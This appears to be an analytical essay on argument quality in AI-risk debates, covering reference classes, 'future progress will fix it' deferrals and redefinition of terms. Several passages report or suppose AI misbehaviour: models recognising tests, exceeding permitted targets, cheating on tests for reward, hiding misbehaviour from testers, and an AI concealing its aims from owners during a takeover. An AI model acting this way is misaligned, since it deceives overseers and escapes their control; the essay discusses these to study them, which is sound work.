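Etzioni's looms belong to the class of past inventions. To calculate what a run of harmless cases implies about the next one, Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked those for which he could imagine a story that ended in something like extinction. None of them caused it.

Counting alone would give a rate of zero out of however many there were, but nobody should conclude that the next invention is certain to be harmless. Freitas-Groff therefore starts with a distribution over the possible rates, called Beta(0.5, 0.5). It has an average of 50% and puts much of its weight on rates close to 0 or close to 1. Each harmless case shifts the weight towards low rates. After *n* harmless cases and no catastrophes, the estimate for the next case is

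0.5 / (*n* + 1)

The formula gives 50% when there are no cases. Freitas-Groff grouped the threatening inventions into categories and got 5% for the fifty-year estimate, which corresponds to nine categories. Counting the inventions individually gave 0.6%, which corresponds to 81. He also estimated how many past technologies he would have found threatening, based on the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly call an extinction risk. That gave 6.3%, or about seven cases.

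The same history yields answers that differ by a factor of ten depending on, for example, whether several related weapons count as one invention or several. Neither way of counting is wrong, but if a single cause made all those weapons harmless to humanity as a whole, they amount to roughly one piece of evidence, and counting them separately exaggerates what people have learned from them.

The estimate also depends on the starting distribution. If every rate from 0 to 1 were equally likely at the outset, the estimate would be 1 / (*n* + 2), which is about 9% for nine cases and 1.2% for 81. Freitas-Groff thinks his own figures are probably too high, because they start from 50% and ignore that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

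He also asked how high the true rate could be without making the record very surprising. If each category had carried a 40% chance of extinction, we would have had a 1% chance of getting through all nine unharmed, so nine harmless categories are strong evidence only against rates of around 40% or more. If we count 81 separate inventions instead, that threshold falls to about 5.5%. Our past safety is good evidence that new technologies don't usually kill everyone, but poor evidence that the chance is below 1%.

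Any record of extinctions has a further problem: if one of those inventions had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. People who look back will find an unbroken run of survival whether the true extinction rate was low or high, so the run is weaker evidence of safety than a similar run of safe flights would be. Freitas-Groff raises this problem mainly for natural risks, such as asteroids, and thinks it affects recent man-made risks less. One way to reduce the problem is to check how often warnings came true about disasters that leave survivors, such as wars, epidemics and industrial accidents.

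### Opening or closing the discussion

The outside view has a good reputation because of results like those on textbooks and railways. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, complains that people now use the term to give quite different methods the same credibility. He has heard it used for extending a trend, averaging several models, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or to the crowd, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. His lists of things people call "outside view" and "inside view" both include one well-known model of when AI will arrive. He thinks each of these methods has its place. But the research on planning supports only the use of reference classes, and someone who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" may have no reference class in mind. Kokotajlo recommends that people drop the term and name the method they are using.

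One commenter replied that people usually make clear which method they mean, and that the problem is the word "the". Saying "an outside view" implies that there are others. When an optimist says that the outside view is against AI doom, either naming the method or changing "the" to "an" would help, because people would then naturally ask which reference class the optimist is using and why.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky objects to people who name a class of past cases and then treat any further argument as an excuse. He adds this to his list of ways people cut off debate, but accepts that it can be right to stop there. If a student has planned to finish work ten days early three times and finished one or two days early each time, one can ignore the student's reasons why this time will be different, because the new case is as similar to the past ones as they are to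 each other. Yudkowsky thinks the invention of farming and the arrival of self-improving AI are not similar in this way, so the student's case doesn't justify ignoring further arguments about AI.

Hanson, whom the post named as an example, replied in the comments that the charge was unfair. He said that he had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that his growth figures were only one of his contributions. He also wrote that saying a type of argument tends to be weak is different from trying to end a conversation. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to do that. The distinction is useful because people can dispute the claim that arguments like theirs have a poor record, but a refusal to hear their argument gives them nothing to dispute. Freitas-Groff takes the same side, and describes his classes as "a start rather than an end to the conversation".

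In *The Outside View isn't magic*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) argues that the outside view shows that a model of the situation has left something out or that the person using it is biased. Once someone finds the missing part, the reference class of similar cases is no longer needed. His example is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A minister who rewards schools for higher test scores could learn from the failures of similar schemes. But people also understand that those schemes fail because schools find ways to raise scores without teaching better. This explanation also covers the exceptions. A central bank that aims at economic growth has little reason to fear that a shoe factory will falsify its sales, because one factory has too little influence on the total to gain by it.

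Armstrong doubts Hanson's series of growth stages because it has few data points and each stage already has its own explanation, which he thinks makes a common law behind them unlikely. A commenter suggested that several of the stages may share a cause in the way innovations spread, and Armstrong did not persuade him otherwise. By then they were arguing about the causes of the Industrial Revolution, a question that evidence can help answer.

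Armstrong makes an exception for human bias, because the same bias can affect predictions about different subjects. If people who predict disaster tend to exaggerate, they may do so about AI as much as about food supplies. In Pollock's terms, a record of exaggeration undercuts a forecaster's word, but not an argument that listeners can check step by step, such as the case from goals and power. Good records have a similar limit. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, argues that people who expected rapid AI progress have earned a hearing. For example, the forecasts for 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 proved very accurate overall, though they mostly erred by underestimating AI revenue. That accuracy is a reason to listen to their next forecasts of AI progress, but a weaker reason to accept what anyone who expected rapid progress says about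 extinction.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Someone who wants past mistakes to count against a new claim should name the reference class before looking up its record. This is seldom possible in the debate about AI, because everyone already knows roughly what the popular classes show. The person making the argument can instead ask the opponent to agree on a class, and on a rule for what counts as a false alarm, before either of them starts counting. Another option is to do what Freitas-Groff did and report several classes, including those that weaken the argument. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) similarly warns against relying on a single class for difficult forecasts.

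Judging a new warning about AI by past alarms requires counting the alarms that proved right as well as those that proved wrong. The share that came true is relevant to whether the new one will. Warnings about tobacco that people ignored count as correct alarms. Dangers that nobody foresaw don't count, because nobody raised an alarm, though they are relevant to how often new technologies cause harm.

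Finally, the arguer needs a reason why the new case belongs in the class, and that reason should relate to what caused the earlier results. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) accepts that most projects run late and most start-ups stay small, but argues that these rates may not apply to AI. Whether they do depends on why the earlier cases turned out as they did. If earlier technologies proved safe because their first failures were small, the comparison depends on Shah's forecast that AI's first failures will be small too. If humans displaced gorillas and other animals because they wanted the same land and were better at taking it, the pessimist has to show that an AI would want what people need. The optimist can answer that people will design the AI, whereas gorillas had no part in designing humans.

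## When is "future progress will fix it" a fair reply?

When someone points out a defect in AI, people often reply that later systems won't have it. Optimists use this reply, called deferral, to answer worries about safety, and pessimists use it to explain how a future AI would get past the obstacles to taking over.

Whether "future progress will fix it" addresses an objection depends on why the critic expects the defect to last. Suppose a capability sceptic argues that AI will never manage a large software project because today's models lose track of their plans. This assumes that later models will share the weakness, and the reply challenges that assumption. Turing made the same point about people who generalised from machines with very little storage. But if the sceptic adds that models learn from text, which seldom records how people keep track of their plans, "later models will be better"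 is no answer, because it ignores that reason.

### The many mansions reply

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle attacked what he called strong AI, the view that running the right program is enough to produce understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with English rules for matching Chinese symbols to others. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man uses the rules to send back answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding.

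Searle also answered the many mansions reply, which was that his argument applied only to the computers of the day. Its proponents argued that if understanding depends on some special causal process in the brain, people will eventually build devices with that process, and those devices will be artificial intelligence too.

Searle did not dispute the prediction. He thought that human beings are machines that understand, and he saw no reason in principle why people could not build others. He complained that the many mansions reply replaced strong AI's precise claim, that mental processes are computations on symbols, with the claim that AI is whatever artificially produces thought. His objection to strong AI no longer applied, but only because the new claim was not definite enough to test.

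The robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, was more useful. Its supporters proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols would be connected to the world. Searle took this as an admission that symbols alone were not enough. He also tested the proposal by imagining the man inside the robot, receiving some of his symbols from the camera, and argued that the man would understand no more than before. Many philosophers disagree, but they and Searle can argue about it because the reply's supporters said what was missing, whereas the many mansions reply refers only to whatever the missing part turns out to be.

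People can change the claim in the same way when they argue about language models. One sceptical argument that Cappelen and colleagues collected is that making these models larger may never enable them to plan. "Then someone will invent a different kind of model" is a relevant reply if the claim was that AI will become powerful somehow. But someone who claimed that larger language models will be enough abandons that claim by giving this reply, along with any forecast based on how fast the models are growing.

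### Popper's cheque

Three years before Searle's paper, the philosopher Karl Popper's *The New Promissory Materialism* (1977) criticised materialists who accepted that their theory could not yet meet the objections to it but promised that brain research would vindicate it. They predicted that people would talk less about thoughts and more about brain processes, until minds seemed as outdated as witches. Popper compared this to promising to abolish elephants by no longer talking about them. He objected that the materialists had not based their prediction on any survey of brain research and had not tried to resolve the difficulties.

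Popper then wrote a better reply on the materialists' behalf. Later theories have often corrected well-tested ones, and even what people took to be plain observations, so a future theory might correct what people now report about their own experience. Popper accepted that this could happen, but he compared the argument to a cheque drawn on the materialist's future prospects. It relies only on the fact that all knowledge is fallible, so anyone could use it to protect any theory from any evidence.

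In *Promissory Metaphysics*, Lane defends materialists by arguing that their kind of science has produced astounding results and that its tools are still in their infancy. Those results are some evidence that it will also explain consciousness, but most of them concern other problems, and success in explaining vision is more relevant than success in chemistry. Similarly, the fact that science has solved hard problems before is a weak argument that researchers will learn to align AI. It would be much stronger evidence if methods that corrected misbehaviour in earlier AI systems had still worked on the next system.

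### What the first AI researchers promised

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers had misread their own record. He borrowed the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who used it in the 1960s for the assumption that an early success is the first step on a path to the goal. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by carrying on.

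Dreyfus and Dreyfus recount that by 1955 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had concluded that a computer's strings of bits could stand for anything in the real world and programs could supply the rules relating them. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997, 29 years after their deadline. A reviewer of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books agreed with him that small early successes had made researchers overconfident.

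Dreyfus was overconfident too. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the computer scientist Papert (1968) mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played it. As late as 2012, Dreyfus wrote that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or that AI was even possible.

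Dreyfus was right, however, that the early programs were a poor guide to how AI would advance. He and his brother distinguished two schools of AI, one based on logic and the other on statistics and a simplified picture of the brain. Newell and Simon belonged to the first. Today's leading models are neural networks that learn from data, and they descend from the second. People who said in 1965 that computers would one day prove important theorems were correct, but the success of the logic programs was not a good reason to think so.

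### What recent tests show about capabilities

Since 2025, people who said that later models would overcome the weaknesses of current ones have often quickly been proved right. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, the QbitAI reporter henry (2026) writes that scores rose from about 5% at the launch in July 2025 to the 97.6% that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved in September 2026. The test's makers had written that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades, but it solved the last of them after 14 months.

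Two other tests cover a wider range of work. Humanity's Last Exam consists of difficult questions from many academic subjects. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The first scores are in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), and the latest scores for both are in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

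| Test | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

The two FrontierMath scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 the test's makers corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The faulty problems could have made the first models look worse than they were. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives the best early score as 6.3%, or 3 correct answers out of the 48 problems kept private. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to answer correctly, 3 out of the remaining 29 would be only about 10%, so correcting the errors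 explains little of the rise.

A different worry is that the models had seen the answers. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier comparison of models. But GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means that it solved 40 of the 41 private problems that remain, so it must have solved nearly all those that OpenAI had not seen. Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, scored 90.2%. The mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

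A sceptic who said in 2025 that AI could not do research-level mathematics has therefore lost that argument. The scores are weaker evidence about other abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 points on a combined index of mathematics tests but scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

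Even within mathematics, how capable AI looks depends on what one measures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other systems solved none. By then AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, both well-known open problems. These successes show that AI can make important discoveries, but not how often it succeeds, because people seldom announce failed attempts. Someone who claims that AI will soon solve any given open problem at low cost needs evidence of how often it succeeds.

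### Will AI do the safety research?

When critics object that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, optimists sometimes reply that AI will work it out. In the usual version, developers build a system that is good enough to do alignment research but too weak to be dangerous. People check its work and use the results to align a somewhat more capable system, which helps to align the next one. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, but it disbanded the team in 2024.

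Unlike the many mansions reply, this one includes a mechanism, and the general progress of automated research gives it some support. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models before release, thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

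Faster research does not by itself make AI safer, because it also brings dangerous systems sooner. Suppose that, at today's pace, a dangerous system is ten years away and the methods to control it are twenty. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the dangerous system arrives in one year and the methods in two. The methods arrive first only if safety research speeds up more than twice as much as the research that leads to the dangerous system.

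If AI improves most at work that is easy to check, it may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. METR found that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier model on verifiable tasks, those whose results can be checked. Researchers can check whether a model writes faster code by running the code and timing it, but they have no such simple check for hidden aims, since a model that is hiding its aims may behave just like one that has none.

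An optimist can point out that some alignment work is measurable. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways of training older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, so the effect of the training carried over from giving advice to the model's own conduct. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

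In the same experiments, training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its behaviour in separate audits. A falling rate of misbehaviour on a test therefore does not by itself show that the problem is going away. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic warned more generally that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

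This makes it hard to interpret results such as one in OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on an important kind of misbehaviour. But a model would also score zero if it had learned to respect limits only in situations like this one. An optimist who cites the result should be able to show a similar fall in tests that differ from anything in the model's training.

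These findings support a modest version of the reply, that researchers are learning to reduce some kinds of misbehaviour and that AI will help them do it faster. They don't yet support the claim that alignment research will keep up with capabilities, since none of them compares the two rates of progress. In a separate review, METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities, and progress will remove that protection.

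### "A superintelligence would find a way"

Pessimists also appeal to future progress. When someone objects that an AI would need money, factories or secrecy to take over, a pessimist may reply that a superintelligence would find a way. *The Problem*, an essay by pessimists, gives reasons to expect such an AI to be very capable: computers can have far more memory than brains, they already produce prose and code much faster than people, and AIs could rewrite themselves, with each improvement speeding up the next. A critic can still ask how that ability would overcome a particular obstacle, and when the AI would acquire it.

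The question of timing came up in an exchange about Robin Hanson's views. *AI risk, again* (Hanson, 2023) lists what would have to happen for one small AI project to "foom", meaning to grow suddenly from a tiny part of the world economy into something more powerful than all the rest of it. The project would have to keep its crucial innovation from its rivals. The AI would have to manage its own enormous internal coordination problems, and to have plans of its own rather than serve as a tool. Its owners would have to fail to notice that its aims had changed, or fail to stop it, either because it grew too fast or because it had hidden its intentions beforehand. Hanson expected the next economic transition to last about a decade, which he thought would give ordinary testing plenty of time to reveal such problems.

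*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, written by a pessimist, goes through this list. On rivals, it replies that a superintelligence could create its own economy from scratch, and on coordination, that a superintelligence's powers would dwarf the difficulty. Both replies assume that the AI is already superintelligent. One commenter objected that the AI becomes superintelligent only after it has outgrown all the others, so its superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth.

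The objection is correct, and it applies to any argument that uses an AI's later powers to explain how it got them. To answer it, a pessimist has to explain the owners' failure using only the abilities the AI has at the time or the owners' weaknesses.

Another commenter did this without assuming a superintelligence. The commenter argued that developers had no good measure of the qualities that make a model dangerous, and no automatic way to stop training when a model reached some level of them. Most developers did not expect a sudden jump in ability, so they might not install such a safeguard even if they could. If they did, and it stopped the training, the managers might decide to continue, or an employee who thought the danger exaggerated might take the discovery to a less careful competitor.

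The first commenter replied that businesses track revenue closely and would quickly investigate if customers began to leave. The other answered that a lot of software is full of bugs anyway, and that an AI planning a takeover would have no reason to lose its owners money before it succeeded. Heartbleed supports the point about bugs. It was a serious flaw in encryption software that much of the internet relied on, and it went unnoticed for about two years. But a bug does not grow more powerful while people overlook it, so the example shows only that testers miss things.

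The evidence that some current models recognise tests supports the pessimist, because it shows that a system far short of superintelligence can already defeat some tests. But researchers noticed the behaviour, which gives Hanson's side some support too. The two sides still disagree about whether researchers would notice in time if a model were improving much faster, and that depends mostly on how fast an AI could improve itself.

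Hanson later put the chance of the whole scenario at much less than 1% because it requires several rare developments. Five independent requirements with a 30% chance each, for example, would have about a 0.2% chance of all being met. But a reader pointed out that two of Hanson's rare developments, a sudden advance and one that improves many abilities at once, would probably occur together, because an AI that could improve itself might produce both. The more the requirements share a cause, the more multiplying their separate chances underestimates the chance of meeting them all.

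Hanson also made a deferral of his own in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview. He argued that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and could spend the resources on something else in the meantime. He later added that people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. The pessimist in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepted that people today know as little about controlling future AI, but objected that nobody in 1500 expected to face those weapons within a decade or two, or to go extinct if the first attempt to control them failed. Waiting to learn more is sensible if people will still have time to use what they learn, so Hanson's deferral depends on the same forecast of a slow transition as his confidence in testing.

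### What a fair deferral includes

A person who answers an objection by pointing to future progress should be able to explain how that progress would fix the problem, cite a measured trend in the relevant quantity, and say what result or missed deadline would count as failure.

The mechanism has to address the critic's reason for expecting the defect to last. Suppose a critic says that models cheat on tests because training rewards a high score no matter how the model gets it. Replying that training methods will improve does not address that cause. A more specific reply is that developers will reward models for admitting that they could not do the task, which would remove the cause at least in part. The critic can then ask whether the new reward would create other problems.

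A mechanism can sound convincing and still fail, as the plans of the early AI researchers did, so the speaker also needs to show that the specific defect the critic raised is already shrinking. Rising mathematics scores are relevant to whether AI will do research, but they are weak evidence about whether it will do what its owners want. Sometimes nobody can measure the relevant quantity yet, as in most arguments about superintelligence. In those cases, the speaker can still offer the mechanism as a hypothesis, but should not expect the critic to drop the objection.

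The condition for failure keeps the speaker from renewing the promise indefinitely. Simon and Newell deserve some credit for giving their chess prediction a ten-year limit, which let everyone see by 1968 that they had been wrong. Anyone who repeated the prediction with a new date then owed an explanation of what had gone wrong with the old one, though the failure did not show that a computer would never win at chess.

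A pessimist might meet all these conditions by saying that models will learn to hide misbehaviour from testers, because training punishes only the misbehaviour that people see. The pessimist would then show that hidden misbehaviour had become more common in recent models, and agree to give up the claim if it became rarer over the next two years while models grew more capable. An optimist could predict the opposite for the same figures, and they could then check whose prediction was right.

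The date also matters when the harm could be permanent. Programmers can still add a promised improvement to a chess program if it arrives late. But if pessimists are right that people could not recover from losing control of a superintelligence, the safety methods have to work before anyone builds one. So an optimist who expects those methods by 2030 has not answered an objection to building one in 2028.

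## When does redefining a word answer an objection?

Searle objected that supporters of the many mansions reply kept the term "artificial intelligence" but changed what it covered. People often change a word's meaning when they meet an awkward case, and sometimes they are right to. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) gives one of the best accounts of when they are right. Its example is a dispute among mathematicians over which solids count as polyhedra, retold as a conversation between a teacher and his pupils, with the real mathematicians in the footnotes.

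### A formula and its monsters

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in the number of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F): V − E + F comes to 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The pupils guess that this holds for every polyhedron, and the teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. There is now one face fewer, so the total should be 1. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
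2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged. The cube needs five diagonals, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one by one, in an order that keeps the total the same. The last triangle has three corners, three edges and one face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The total was therefore 1 after the cut and 2 before it. Then a pupil called Alpha describes a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil, Gamma, wants to abandon the formula. Delta refuses and calls the hollow cube a monster. Delta says that a polyhedron is a surface, and that Alpha has therefore described two polyhedra, one inside the other.

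Alpha accepts this and joins two triangular pyramids at a single corner. They form one surface, but 7 − 12 + 8 = 3. Delta answers that the faces of a polyhedron must connect in a way that rules this out. Alpha produces a picture frame, for which the total is 0, and Delta adds a condition about the planes that pass through the hole. Lakatos calls this method monster-barring. The formula keeps the same wording but covers fewer solids each time, and nobody can tell which solid Delta will exclude next.

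Alpha sarcastically suggests that Delta define a polyhedron as anything for which the formula holds. The formula would then be true by definition, but people would have to check that it held for a solid before they could call that solid a polyhedron. Lakatos's footnotes show that mathematicians have seriously done something close to this. Ludwig Schläfli rejected one star-shaped solid as "not a genuine polyhedron" because it did not satisfy the formula. *Mathematical Monsters* (2019) compares monster-barring to the "no true Scotsman" move, in which someone says that no Scotsman would do a certain thing, hears of one who did, and replies that he is not a true Scotsman.

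A pupil called Beta prefers what Lakatos calls exception-barring. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) explains that a monster-barrer denies that the counterexamples are real, whereas Beta accepts them and restricts the formula to solids that seem safe, such as convex ones, which have no dents or holes. Downing (2019) notes in *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations* that there may be further exceptions among the solids that seem safe, and that the restriction may exclude solids that obey the formula. *Euler's theorem under the microscope* describes a solid that is not convex but still obeys the formula, with 32 corners, 90 edges and 60 triangular faces (32 − 90 + 60 = 2). Beta misses such cases because he guesses which solids are safe without looking at the proof.

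The teacher does look at the proof, to find which lemma, or intermediate claim, the picture frame breaks. It is the first. A rubber picture frame with one face cut out will not stretch flat, and neither will the hollow cube. So he makes that lemma a condition of the formula, which now applies to every polyhedron that will stretch flat with a face removed. Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation.

The result is better than Delta's or Beta's because the proof explains why the exceptions are exceptions. The formula still covers many solids that Beta excluded, and people can check whether a solid will stretch flat without counting its corners. The condition also proved useful for other purposes. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the solids that obey the formula are those equivalent to a sphere, a class worth distinguishing. According to Currie's *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*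 (1979), the excluded solids can lead mathematicians to a more general formula. They did so here, and in the general formula each tunnel through a solid lowers the total by 2.

Delta's one good point is that Alpha may be the one changing the word. Currie agrees that critics can stretch a concept too far. Someone could insist on calling a mathematical function a polyhedron and demand to know how many edges it has. Refusing such a case is reasonable, but the reason can't be that it would damage the formula.

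### When a machine passes the test

The "AI effect" is the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler put it as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." As a definition, this has the same fault as Alpha's joke. It makes "machines are not intelligent" true whatever machines do, so a sceptic who relies on it cannot use that statement to predict that a machine will fail at anything.

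But people can also discover that a test was a poor one. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not. His guess had relied on the hidden lemma that nothing could play so well without abilities that also work outside chess. Deep Blue played by examining about a hundred million positions a second and could do nothing else. Hofstadter found the false lemma and gave up the claim that depended on it. He would have been monster-barring if he had instead said that Deep Blue was not really playing chess.

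A sceptic who identifies the faulty assumption behind a test also commits to a prediction. If chess was a poor test because fast search is enough to win, machines that rely on search should do badly at tasks with too many possibilities to search, and the sceptic should be impressed by a machine that does well at them. Someone who said in 2025 that research mathematics was beyond AI, and now says it never required much intelligence, should similarly explain what the test missed.

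Enthusiasts sometimes use the AI effect to dismiss objections too. When a critic questions a test result, they answer that sceptics always move the goalposts. This complaint is fair against someone who accepted the test and then rejected it without a reason, but often the people who reject a test are not the people who proposed it. Even a critic who has changed position several times may be right that a model was trained on the answers.

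### "It only predicts the next word"

A language model writes by calculating which token (a word or a piece of a word) is likely to come next, adding one, and repeating. Sceptics often conclude from this that it cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this kind of inference the "Redescription Fallacy". The critic describes the system as statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token prediction, and infers that it could not possibly be a good model of some mental ability. But a pocket calculator can add even though it only switches electric currents on and off, so the critic also needs to give a reason why a system that fits the description could not have the ability.

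Predicting the next word can require other abilities. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system could apply logic or repeat a memorised sentence. "It predicts the next word" is true in either case, so it doesn't help to decide between them. Grzankowski (2024) similarly argues in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that a model predicts tokens whether it is writing about baseball or baking, so prediction alone cannot explain why the two outputs differ.

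Sceptics have better arguments than this one, and *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two of them. In the paper, "deflationists" think it is always a mistake to attribute mental states to language models, and "inflationists" think it is sometimes correct.

One deflationist argument is that models' abilities break down too easily. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that the student has memorised the answers. Similarly, a model that solves a problem but fails when a few details change may never have had the ability that its original answer suggested. This argument doesn't depend on any special meaning of "reasoning", and further tests can support or weaken it.

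Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters. Some models have also failed on a changed version of an old riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the man's son, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but the models gave this answer even when the riddle said the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to asking people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many say two, without noticing that the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason.

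These explanations may be correct, but they are easy to abuse. An enthusiast who treats every success as evidence of reasoning and every failure as a slip is monster-barring, because no result can then count against the claim that models reason. The comparison with the Moses illusion is also loose, because people may be less likely than models to fall for the altered riddle, as Grzankowski and colleagues accept.

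The other deflationist argument is that developers trained the models to predict text, so we can explain what they write without mentioning beliefs or reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues say this argument works only if the explanation from training conflicts with the mental one and is the better of the two. They doubt that the explanations usually conflict. Most people accept that both brain cells and beliefs cause a person's actions, so a deflationist who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out beliefs has to explain why brain cells don't.

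They also doubt that "it was trained to predict text" is usually the better explanation, although it is simpler. Psychologists use a story about two girls, Sally and Anne, to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. If a model answers correctly because it can represent what other people believe, it should also do well on different problems about mistaken beliefs. "It was trained to predict text" doesn't predict whether the model will succeed or fail on those problems, because it fits both results equally well.

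The deflationist's argument is strongest for consciousness. Models learned from people's extensive writing about their pains and pleasures, so a model would be likely to produce sentences such as "I am in pain" whether or not it felt anything. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that the explanation from training and the explanation from feeling do compete here, and the one from training accounts fully for the words. In Pollock's terms, this undercuts the model's reports as evidence of consciousness, but it doesn't show that the model feels nothing.

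Deflationists can also accuse their opponents of redefinition. Grzankowski and colleagues attribute mental states to models only where an undemanding account of those states is plausible. On one such account, a belief is an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and plays the right part in causing behaviour. A deflationist can answer that nobody denied that models have states like this, and that people usually mean something richer by "belief". Grzankowski and colleagues anticipate the charge that their claim has become trivial, and reply that these conditions are not arbitrary because they pick out a real and genuinely mental kind of state, even if human beliefs involve more.

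That answer works for purposes such as predicting what a model will do, because the thin notion of belief concerns the causes of behaviour. It doesn't help determine whether a model can suffer, and Grzankowski and colleagues themselves advise more caution about consciousness. An inflationist who persuades people that models have beliefs in the thin sense, and then says that anything with beliefs deserves moral concern, has switched to the rich sense without defending it.

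### Has general intelligence arrived?

Enthusiasts can lower a standard as easily as sceptics can raise one. "Artificial general intelligence" has never had an agreed meaning. OpenAI's 2018 charter described it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a different threshold for their contract, systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. The change had a practical reason, since companies need contract terms they can check. But a system could earn that much without being able to do most jobs. Someone who cited the profits as proof that AGI had arrived, and then concluded that most jobs could now be automated, would be switching from the contract's definition to the charter's.

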